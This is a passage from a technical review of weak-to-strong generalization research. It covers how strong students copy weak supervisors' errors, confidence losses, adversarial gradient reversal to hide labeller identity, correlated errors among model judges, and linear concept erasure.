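We can combine the two ideas by requiring that, among statements with the same true label, the student's average output is the same where the supervisor errs as where it doesn't. The functions that meet this condition form a convex set that includes the truth, so the theorem applies again. With supervisor A, the best fit in that set is the student that predicts 0.8 and 0.2, even if the student can represent double negatives. Squared loss rewards a student only for following the supervisor's errors on average, so it is enough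 to remove this simple relationship, much as linear erasers do for activations. But we again need to know *y* to impose the requirement.

In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, the improvement almost exactly equaled the misfit, both on synthetic tasks and when small models supervised a larger one in predicting properties of molecules such as solubility. When they reversed the roles, so that the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy was lost. Disagreement therefore indicates improvement only if we already have reason to think that the student's representation is better. They also found that the smaller network learned the better representation when there was little pretraining data.

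### Extensions of the theorem

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) remove some of these assumptions in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, which extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and their guarantee requires the student to minimize it in the opposite direction from ordinary training. The functions a classifier can learn usually don't form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju average the outputs of many classification layers. Their error term approaches zero as the number of layers grows, and about 100 layers were enough in their experiments.

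*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) assumes neither convexity nor that the student can represent the truth. Its analysis averages over the supervisors that training could have produced. The error term is zero when the student's predictions match the average prediction of the supervisors that could have led to that student. In the paper's experiments, students that learned from the combined labels of several weak models had a lower test loss than students that learned from one. Averaging removes mistakes on which the supervisors differ, but a mistake they all make, such as misreading double negatives, remains.

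The misfit also limits how much a student can improve. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a classifier's improvement over its supervisor can't exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. Training on weak labels minimizes that disagreement, so it lowers the limit on improvement. In *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) prove that simple fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, and propose refining the labels instead.

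Other results show when a student can escape its supervisor's errors without any penalty. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a student and supervisor that are two-layer networks differing only in width. In the best case, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. For other targets and stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student with no more capacity than its supervisor can surpass it, but in some cases only if the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large. With too many, the student inherits the supervisor's noise. These results depend on something that stops the student from fully fitting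 the weak labels, and nothing may stop a strong student that has plenty of labels and a supervisor whose errors follow simple patterns.

Li and Cai give an exact formula for how much a student improves on its supervisor when the student finds the best squared-loss fit among linear combinations of fixed features. The improvement equals the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't represent, minus the part of the truth that it can't represent. Neither part can be calculated from weak labels alone. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are identical, but the truth differs. Training on one supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Without trusted labels, any procedure for deciding whether the student has improved will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two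 worlds.

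## Experiments on how far strong students copy weak supervisors' errors

A penalty on information about a supervisor's errors is useful only if students trained without it copy those errors. Burns and colleagues measured this in 2023 by counting how often students and supervisors gave the same answer on test items. A student that never repeats an error can agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor is right, so agreement above the supervisor's accuracy suggests copying. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student agrees with it on 85% of items, the student must be repeating at least a quarter of the errors. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling.

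Students were far from copying all of their supervisors' errors, though. On 22 language datasets, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. But students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap on chess puzzles, and students usually recovered about 10% of it on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

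Burns and colleagues also looked separately at the items the supervisor got wrong. Larger students agreed with these errors less often than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data is limited.

Agreement on errors can overstate imitation, because some questions are hard for both models. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fine-tune another copy of the student on true labels and look at the questions that this copy gets right and the supervisor gets wrong. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 of the same language tasks, the weakly supervised students answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. Each question has two possible answers,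 so on the other 28% the students gave the supervisor's wrong answer even though they were capable of learning the right one.

The weakly supervised students were right on 42.2% of the items that the supervisor got right and the copy trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge the students gained from their supervisors. Two training runs can also differ by chance on borderline items, so neither percentage measures only the supervisor's influence. But if part of the 42.2% comes from the supervisor, a penalty that keeps the student from learning its supervisor's predictions could remove useful knowledge along with the errors.

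In the same experiments, the students began with an average accuracy of 75.1%. Weak supervision raised it by 7.4 percentage points and true labels by 11.2, so a method that made weak supervision as good as true labels would add another 3.8 points.

Goel and colleagues also compared each supervisor with its student before training, measuring how much their answers agreed beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to the supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the models, and it weakens to −0.35 after controlling for them. To show that similarity causes the smaller gains, and is not just correlated with them, researchers would need a way to make models less similar without making them less capable.

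### Copying late in training

Students can pick up their supervisor's errors gradually. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy on true labels rise and then fall during the first pass through the training data. The students were still seeing new examples when their accuracy fell, so they were learning general patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing particular examples, as in ordinary overfitting.

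Stopping each run when the student did best on true labels raised the recovered share of the gap by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, the share was also 10 points higher than when training stopped at the student's best match to the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because they used true labels from the test to choose the stopping point. Still, the result suggests that a separate set of trusted labels could reduce copying even if used only to decide when to stop.

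*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes one way this decline can happen in a simple neural network. The student starts with knowledge from pretraining that its supervisor lacks, and the weak labels teach it an easier, more specialized skill. Too much training on those labels can make the student forget what it learned in pretraining.

Methods that only make the labels harder to fit did little to help. Burns and colleagues tried several kinds of regularization, including restricting how far fine-tuning could change the model, and found no significant improvement. Adding random noise to the weak labels made the students imitate their supervisors less, especially early in training, but the students did not end up more accurate. A penalty could likewise make the student worse at predicting its supervisor without making it more accurate.

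Copying the supervisor's errors also doesn't erase information about the correct answers from the student's activations. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on true labels and averaged their accuracy over several language tasks. Probes on the original model reached 72%, and probes on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned entirely on true labels. Weak supervision therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. The probes were also noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers.

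### The confidence loss

The most successful remedy for the language tasks was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. EleutherAI explains that its simplest form is equivalent to replacing each weak label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

The student's current answer is its prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight that answer gets in the training target. Suppose the supervisor gives the statement "It is not false that copper conducts electricity" a 10% chance of being true, while the student gives it 70%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 10%. With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 55%, so the student can keep answering "true". But if the student already leans towards "false", the target is 5%, and training makes it more confident in the error.

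The confidence loss therefore depends on the student starting with better answers than its supervisor. It requires no trusted labels and no measurement of the information the student carries about the supervisor, so it is much easier to apply than a penalty on that information.

When the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, the student recovered a median of nearly 80% of the gap with the confidence loss, up from about 25% without it. Burns and colleagues found that students trained this way agreed with their supervisors less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the students agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels they had trained on. But for smaller students, the method performed slightly worse than ordinary training.

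EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using the half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. It tested 25 datasets and set aside four on which every model was nearly perfect. The students outperformed their supervisors on the other 21. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). Both tests account for the size of each difference, so some of the losses must have been large compared with the gains. Burns and colleagues had also found little effect with models of roughly this size, so we can't tell from the replication whether the large improvement for bigger students would recur.

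EleutherAI also tried to clean the training data with its Llama probes, and these probes predicted the weak labels. In one version, it removed the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the supervisor. In another, it replaced the supervisor's labels with the probe's predictions. Both methods generally did worse than ordinary training, although they helped on some datasets.

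The probes in these experiments changed only the labels and left all the information in the student's activations, so the experiments did not test erasure. The probes could also preserve the errors that a penalty is meant to address. If a probe can detect double negatives, it will predict that the supervisor marks the copper statement "false". The probe and the supervisor then agree, so the wrong label stays in the training data. A label that breaks the supervisor's usual pattern is more likely to be removed, even if it is correct.

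### Errors that students can predict

The confidence loss works best when the supervisor's errors aren't already easy for the student to predict. Burns and colleagues tested how much this matters with a simplified experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions. They recorded the activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and trained linear classifiers on them. A supervisor could use only the first *k* numbers in each set of activations, while its student could use those and more. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers.

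Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The researchers compared three kinds of error:

| Errors in the weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Predictable: the supervisor's own mistakes | Students were not much more accurate than their supervisors |
| Unpredictable: true labels flipped at random, to match the supervisors' accuracy | Students were much more accurate than the labels |
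| Mixed: labels from a supervisor using 300 numbers, with random flips added | Students came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips |

In the mixed case, the students copied the predictable errors but not the random ones. If 50 of the supervisor's 200 errors in the running example were random slips and 150 came from double negatives, we would expect a student that recognizes double negatives to repeat only the 150, given enough data.

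A student's performance therefore depends on which weak labels are wrong as well as how many. In a further test on full language models, Burns and colleagues created several sets of weak labels with the same number of errors, placed on random questions, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions about which a strong model was most or least confident. The students' results varied widely. They learned to copy errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's natural errors, while with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

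Theoretical results are similar. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, a student inherits its supervisor's error in full along the directions it learns and suppresses error along the others. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the errors that hold the student back lie in a particular overlap between the two models' representations, and that the student copies fewer mistakes when this overlap is smaller. In an example from Li and Cai, supervisors with the same average squared error leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the supervisor's largest error. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its setting, a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth, no matter how many labels it gets.

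To test the extreme case, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the student its supervisor's answer, so the student could imitate the supervisor by copying one word. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran a related test without a weak supervisor. They gave a Llama model pairs of solutions to maths problems, one correct and one incorrect, and mentioned that a professor had given the answer from one of the two, chosen at random. They then tried to identify which solution the model considered correct, using methods that need no labels for these problems or only labels from a much easier task. Mentioning the professor's answer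 lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution, instead of mentioning a professor, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points.

Canavan and colleagues then tried to remove the professor's influence from the activations using Cluster-Norm. This technique sorts activations into groups and normalizes each group separately, so that a prominent feature such as the professor's opinion should no longer dominate. It did not noticeably improve accuracy, which is some evidence that a distracting belief is difficult to remove even when it is stated in the prompt. But Cluster-Norm has to find the groups on its own, whereas an eraser for supervisor beliefs could use the weak labels to locate what to remove.

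Supervisors can also pick up predictable errors from unrepresentative training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that rely on misleading cues, such as using a desert background to identify a camel. Such cues fail for a minority of pictures. If that minority is equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student, their theory predicts that the student will outperform the supervisor once it has enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

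For these cases, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about after the first round of training. This improved results on several image benchmarks and across ten pairs of models, without anyone having to identify the minority examples. But their theory assumes that the supervisor could have learned the truth from enough good data. A supervisor that can't understand double negatives, for example, would keep making the same errors no matter what share of the data contained them.

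### Methods that use information about errors

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used adversarial training or activation editing to erase information about a supervisor from a weak-to-strong student. Burns and colleagues mention adversarial training as a common way to deal with known biases, but say weak supervision is a harder case because the bias is unknown.

Several recent methods instead use information about the supervisor's errors to improve the labels. Wen and colleagues had teams of Claude agents search for better training methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. One of their methods, which recovered 78%, explicitly models where the supervisor errs:

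1. The strong model gives its own opinion on each example before any training.
2. A separate error model estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. The method combines the weak label, the estimated error rate and the strong model's opinion into a corrected label.
4. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its predictions help to improve the error model for another round.

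The error model is used only during training. A penalty would try to keep knowledge of the supervisor's errors out of the student, while this method corrects the labels so that such knowledge is less useful to the student. If the correction works, imitating the supervisor no longer gives the best fit. The method still needs reliable initial preferences from the strong model. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 on production data, the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the weak signal from the model's initial preferences. The agents could also submit unlimited test predictions, which probably made their best scores on the original dataset somewhat too high.

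Other methods select which labels to use. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network on internal activations to judge which weak labels are correct. Information that a penalty would remove could be useful here, because activations that reveal a double negative also show that the label is probably wrong. However, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that filtering can lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave students worse at hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and on two mathematical benchmarks it recovered up to the whole gap for some models.

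### Model supervisors and human supervisors

Experiments with model supervisors can show which kinds of error a student tends to copy, because researchers know the true labels and can control where the errors fall. They are less useful for predicting how often a student would copy a human supervisor's errors, which may be easier for it to predict than a small model's. If so, the finding that larger students copy fewer errors might not hold for human supervisors, or might even reverse.

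The truth may also be unusually easy to recover in these experiments. Burns and colleagues note that their models had probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, whereas a superhuman model may know things that nobody has written down. To test this, they used image models that had never trained on category labels. A strong model trained on the labels of an older classifier with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on true labels. Students can thus improve on their supervisors without having seen the right answers in pretraining, at least for image recognition.

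The reward-modelling results have a different limitation, which is that the "true" labels in that dataset were themselves human preferences. A student that recovered the whole gap would still have learned any bias the human raters shared. The experiment therefore measures how well a student avoids copying a small model's errors in predicting human preferences, but not how well it avoids copying the raters' own errors.

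Direct evidence about human supervisors is scarcer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) recruited people to write training examples under time pressure, which made the examples less reliable. It reports that models trained on unreliable examples imitate the errors and perform much worse than models trained on correct ones. A common next step is to train the model on people's comparisons between answers, but this failed when the supervision was unreliable. Using the comparisons to replace bad training examples worked better, including for the examples written under time pressure.

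## Experiments with adversaries that hide who labelled the data

The closest tests of a penalty on supervisor information come from datasets with several labellers. In crowd labelling, many people each label part of a dataset. In rule-based labelling, simple rules such as keyword matches assign the labels. Researchers have used gradient reversal to hide who labelled the data in both settings.

### How gradient reversal works

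*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* introduced gradient reversal, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed it further. They divide the network into three parts. A shared encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. A task head predicts the label from those features. A discriminator, which is the adversary, predicts where the input came from or, when the aim is to hide labellers, who labelled it. Each training step then works like this:

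1. The encoder computes features for a batch of examples and passes them to the task head and the discriminator.
2. The task head predicts the labels and the discriminator predicts the labellers, which gives two losses.
3. The task head and the discriminator each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss.
4. A reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator passes features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The encoder therefore adjusts its weights to lower the task loss and raise the discriminator's loss.

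The encoder's update is

change in weights = −μ × (gradient of task loss − λ × gradient of discriminator loss)

where μ sets the size of the step. Suppose that increasing one encoder weight would lower the task loss at a rate of 0.3 and the discriminator's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ at 0.4, the benefit to the task (0.3) outweighs the penalty (0.2), so the weight increases. With λ at 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the weight decreases.

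The gradual rise in λ described earlier applies only to the encoder. Ganin and colleagues trained the discriminator at full strength from the start, so that it would learn as fast as the task head.

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied the same idea to fairness, hiding gender in census records and race in hospital records. The discriminator was updated on one batch and the rest of the network on the next. The two sides have to stay balanced, because the encoder gets weak gradients if the discriminator is too good and uninformative gradients if it is too poor. Pausing updates to whichever side was too far ahead sometimes helped.

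Ganin and colleagues designed their method for cases where the inputs change between training and use, for example from book reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances. The theorem behind it limits the error on the new inputs to the sum of

- the error on the training inputs,
- a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two kinds of input apart,
- the lowest combined error that any one classifier could achieve on both, and
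- terms that shrink as the amount of data grows.

Gradient reversal reduces the second of these, the difference between the inputs. With a weak supervisor, however, the inputs can stay the same while the labels are wrong, so there is no difference to reduce. If the supervisor is wrong 20% of the time, no classifier can match both the weak labels and the true ones, so the lowest combined error is 20%. The theorem then guarantees only that a student that fits the weak labels perfectly is wrong at most about 20% of the time, which is no better than its supervisor.

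### What the discriminator's loss shows

Edwards and Storkey write that minimizing the adversary's performance ensures the features hold little or no information about the hidden property. That would be true if the adversary were perfect, but they also say it is unrealistic to expect the adversary to reach its optimum during training.

Let *z* be the labeller and *r* the features. As with the student's loss on the weak labels, the discriminator's average cross-entropy on new examples can't be lower than the conditional entropy, here H(z|r). Therefore

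I(z;r) = H(z) − H(z|r) ≥ H(z) − discriminator's loss

The discriminator's loss gives only a lower bound on how much information the features hold about the labeller. With two labellers who each label half the data, H(z) is 1 bit. A loss of 0.9 bits shows that the features hold at least 0.1 bits about the labeller, but they could hold the full bit in a form the discriminator hasn't learned to detect. A loss of 1 bit, which guessing achieves, is compatible with any amount of information. Because the encoder may have only hidden the information from this discriminator, researchers also need to train new classifiers on the final features.

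A strong discriminator limits what the student's answers reveal. Edwards and Storkey prove that a classifier's rate of positive answers can't differ between two groups by more than the best discriminator of the same kind could detect. This bound covers the task head only if the discriminator can compute any function the task head can, which Ganin and colleagues also require. The discriminator must also be trained close to its optimum.

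### Who labels which items

Supervisors A and C from the earlier example each mislabel a fifth of the statements, A the double negatives and C the long ones. If each labels a random half of the data, a statement's features don't reveal who labelled it, so the discriminator has to see the label as well. For example, a wrong label on a double negative identifies A. The discriminator can identify the labeller on 40% of the statements if the features reveal the true answer and whether the statement is long or a double negative, but it learns nothing about the labeller if they reveal only the true answer.

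But here the penalty has little to correct, because the student already fits the labels best by giving each answer a 50% probability where A and C disagree.

A student can copy the labellers' errors when the labellers receive different items. Suppose A labels all the statements about chemistry and C all those about history, with the same mix of statements in both topics. A student that recognizes the topic can repeat A's errors on chemistry and C's on history, and match every label. Because the topic indicates the labeller, training against a discriminator can remove it from the features. The student then can't tell whose errors to copy.

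However, the encoder could avoid the penalty by predicting the expected label and passing on only that. A and C each call half of their statements true, so the expected label doesn't reveal who gave it. The student would then copy every error without being penalized. Hiding identity can therefore remove errors that differ between supervisors, but it isn't guaranteed to, even with a perfect discriminator.

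### Hiding annotators in Chinese text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations*, trained a network to find names in text, or named entity recognition (NER). They hired 43 students to mark the names of people and songs in sentences from a chatbot application. Each student had about fifteen minutes of training, and three students labelled each of the 16,948 sentences that remained after cleaning. Five students marked things like brands and materials in two smaller datasets of product titles and shoppers' search queries.

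Their discriminator sees both the sentence and the labels, because they reasoned that it can't identify the annotator from the sentence alone. A "common" branch of the network reads the sentence and feeds both the discriminator and the tagger, the part that marks names. Gradient reversal acts on this branch. Another branch reads the student's labels and feeds only the discriminator, so the tagger doesn't need it after training.

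The F1 score combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of names found, and a perfect score is 100. These are the results against expert labels:

| Data | Same tagger without the adversary | Earlier method that models each annotator | With the adversary | Gain over the same tagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 84.91 | 84.89 | 85.99 | 1.08 |
| Product titles | 73.91 | 74.49 | 75.15 | 1.24 |
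| Search queries | 69.15 | 69.26 | 71.53 | 2.38 |

The gains are small but consistent. They don't show what happens when a tagger loses its information about annotators, because the tagger also takes input from a second, "private" branch that processes the same sentence. This branch isn't penalized, so it can still learn the annotators' habits. Part of the gain could also come from the larger network, since the tagger without the adversary has only the private branch. Yang and colleagues don't report a run with both branches and no adversary, which would separate the two effects.

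They describe a message that repeats the name Xiaobai, in which none of the three students marked the names correctly but the tagger did. The tagger also trained on thousands of other messages, where other students may have marked similar names correctly, so it may not have corrected an error that all the students shared.

*Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) took the opposite approach and gave the network each annotator's identity. The network learns a profile for every annotator, and when it labels new text, it uses the average of all the profiles to represent an expert. On English news labelled by 47 people, this reached an F1 of 77.95, compared with 74.36 for training on all the labels without annotator identities and 75.28 for majority voting. The datasets differ, so we can't rank the two approaches, but information about annotators clearly helped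 here.

### Hiding which rule fired

*KnowMAN* (März, Asgari and colleagues, 2021) studied labels that come from rules instead of people. A rule might mark any film review containing the word "great" as positive. A student trained on such labels can learn to look for the word and ignore the rest of the review, so it also calls "not a great film" positive. KnowMAN's discriminator is trained to predict which rule fired from the encoder's features, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to make this harder. The discriminator doesn't need the label, because the text determines which rule fires.

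The KnowMAN paper tests its method on three tasks: detecting spam comments on YouTube, finding married couples in news articles (Spouse) and judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDb). The inputs were either TF-IDF features, which are word counts weighted towards rare words, or the output of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Setting λ to 0 removes the adversary's influence but keeps the same encoder and task head, so this comparison isolates the adversary's effect better than the one in the Chinese experiments.

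| Task and measure | TF-IDF, λ = 0 | TF-IDF, KnowMAN | DistilBERT, λ = 0 | DistilBERT, KnowMAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, accuracy | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Spouse, F1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| IMDb, accuracy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

KnowMAN scored higher in all six comparisons. The gain was statistically significant on Spouse with both kinds of input and on IMDb with TF-IDF, but not in the other three. For KnowMAN on Spouse with TF-IDF, März and colleagues report an F1 of 0.35, but the precision of 0.16 and recall of 0.72 they also report would give an F1 of about 0.26. If the precision and recall are right, the gain is 5 points instead of 14.

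Training with an adversary did not always give the best score. On Spam, DistilBERT scored 0.90 with KnowMAN and 0.92 with ordinary fine-tuning. The test set has only 250 comments, so the difference is about five comments.

Hiding the rules completely would also be a mistake. Each rule assigns a particular label, so knowing which rule fired means knowing the label. Features that carried no information about the rule would therefore carry none about the label, and the classifier could only guess. März and colleagues describe their aim as blurring the rules' signals, with λ controlling how much. Giving the discriminator the label as well would be safer, because the encoder would then need to hide only which of the rules for that label had fired.

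### Choosing λ needs trusted labels

The best λ varied widely. With TF-IDF features, März and colleagues used 2 for Spam, 5 for Spouse and 4.9 for IMDb. With DistilBERT, they used 1 for IMDb. They searched for good settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide which settings to try next. Each trial is scored on validation data, which is kept out of training. Spam had no validation set, so they took its λ from earlier work on another problem. They conclude that tuning λ on a validation set is crucial.

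The validation labels have to be true. If the same rules had produced them, the search would favor whichever λ best reproduced the rules' errors, which may well be 0. Yang and colleagues likewise used expert labels to choose settings, with 300 labelled sentences for the dialogue data and 100 for each of the other datasets. Although an identity penalty needs only a record of who labelled what, choosing its strength requires trusted labels.

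Ganin and colleagues choose λ without labels for the new inputs. For each λ, they train a classifier, use it to label the new inputs, and train a second classifier on those labels. They then test the second classifier on the original training labels and prefer the λ that gives the lowest error. This works if the original labels are correct. A weak supervisor's labels contain errors, so a student would score better by passing those errors on to the second classifier.

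A small trusted set may also be too noisy for choosing between settings. If a student is right on 80 of 100 trusted items, the standard error of its accuracy is 4 percentage points, so it is hard to choose between settings that differ by one or two points.

Those labels could also go directly into training. When Zhang and colleagues added expert labels for the most informative 1% of their data, F1 rose from 77.95 to 80.97. A fair test of an identity penalty would compare it with other uses of the same trusted labels. Neither the Chinese experiments nor KnowMAN included that comparison.

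### Raters in preference data

Reward models would be a natural place to try hiding who labelled the data, since their training preferences come from many people. As of December 2026, though, no published reward model appears to use an adversary to hide individual raters. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) comes closest, using an adversary to hide what a rater was looking for.

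In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's data, some raters judge how helpful an answer is and others judge how harmless it is. Raters who write their own prompts tend to match them to their objective, so those concerned with harm try to provoke harmful answers. A reward model may then confuse the type of prompt with the objective. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a discriminator to predict the objective from the shared features, and used gradient reversal with λ set to 1. They varied how often prompts matched the rater's objective, using synthetic labels for the mismatched cases.

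When 80% of the training prompts matched, the adversary raised accuracy on mismatched cases from 58.6% to 61.3% and left accuracy on matched cases almost unchanged. When all of them matched, accuracy on mismatched cases was 53.8% without the adversary and 53.5% with it. In that case, the training data contained no examples of how a rater concerned with helpfulness would judge a prompt meant to provoke harm, and an adversary can't supply that information. An adversary would help just as little if only one supervisor labelled the chemistry statements.

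Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's model also doesn't discard the objective entirely. After the shared features, it has a separate head for each objective, and someone has to choose which one to use. The adversary keeps information about the objective out of the shared features, which describe the answer, and the heads bring it back to judge the answer. The equivalent for weak supervision would be a separate head for each supervisor, but none would be trained to give the truth.

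Extending this to individual raters would be difficult in practice because, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), rater IDs are not reliably available. Differences between raters may also be worth keeping. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that in some datasets the variation between users is a scientific signal rather than a nuisance. Two people who prefer answers of different lengths can both be right, unlike two people who disagree about whether copper conducts electricity.

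### Errors that supervisors share

Hiding who made an error does not remove errors that everyone makes, and these are common among human labellers. Chu, Ma and Wang (2020) report in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* that 61% of the annotators of one image dataset mislabelled street scenes as "inside city", and 64% of the annotators of a music dataset mislabelled metal as rock. To handle such errors, they estimate one pattern of confusion that all annotators share and another for each individual, and use a separate network to predict which pattern applies to each label.

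AI supervisors share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on the same items and found that their judgments were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Better supervisors may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

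Using models from different developers might seem to help. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models. They start from a standard formula for how often two judges are wrong together:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In one set of tests, which used a probe to read each model's judgment, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two supervisors each mislabel 200 of 1,000 statements, they would both be wrong on about 98 of them at a correlation of 0.36, about 82 at 0.26, and 40 if their errors were independent.

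The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind of probe, mixing families increased the figure from 8.4% to 8.9%. Gorbett and colleagues attribute only about half of the shared errors to the correlation, and the rest to the models' individual error rates.

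The standard weak-to-strong setup has only one supervisor, so H(z), the entropy of the supervisor's identity, is zero, and every student receives the same penalty whether or not it imitates the supervisor. Researchers could train several small models as supervisors, but the penalty would still miss errors they all share. A single person's errors may also vary, for example with tiredness, so a discriminator could try to predict the labeller's state instead of their identity. That would require a record of each rater's state, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes as usually unavailable, and it would still miss the mistakes a person makes in every state.

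## Linear concept erasure in theory and in tests

An adversary's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a better adversary might still find it. Concept-erasure methods instead compute an edit to an existing model's activations that prevents every classifier in a given class from recovering a chosen property, called the concept, from them. For a weak supervisor, the concept could be the error indicator *e* or the weak label *w*.

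Most of these methods try to hide a concept only from linear classifiers, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. This restriction makes exact guarantees possible. Researchers have mostly tested the methods on concepts such as gender and parts of speech, so we have to work out what the guarantees would mean for a supervisor's errors.

### Removing one direction at a time

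Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out* (2020). It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations. Its weights define a direction *u* in the space of activations.
2. Remove the part of each example's activations that lies along *u*. The classifier then gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and repeat until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

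If *u* has length 1, the second step replaces the activations *x* with *x* − (*x*·*u*)*u*. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each partly predict the same concept. Each round removes one dimension when the concept has two values.

The INLP paper tests the method on GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. At first, a linear classifier perfectly separated male-biased words from female-biased words. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A small neural network still reached 85.0%.

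INLP's repeated projections also remove information unrelated to the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) needed only one projection, along the difference between the two classes' average vectors, while INLP needed 10 to 15. The direction found by each INLP classifier depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the classes, so it may not reflect how the rest are distributed.

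Haghighatkhah and colleagues also show that INLP's apparent improvement of the word vectors didn't come from removing gender. INLP had raised the vectors' correlation with human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489. The single projection left the correlation at 0.373, but adding random projections produced the same improvement as INLP.

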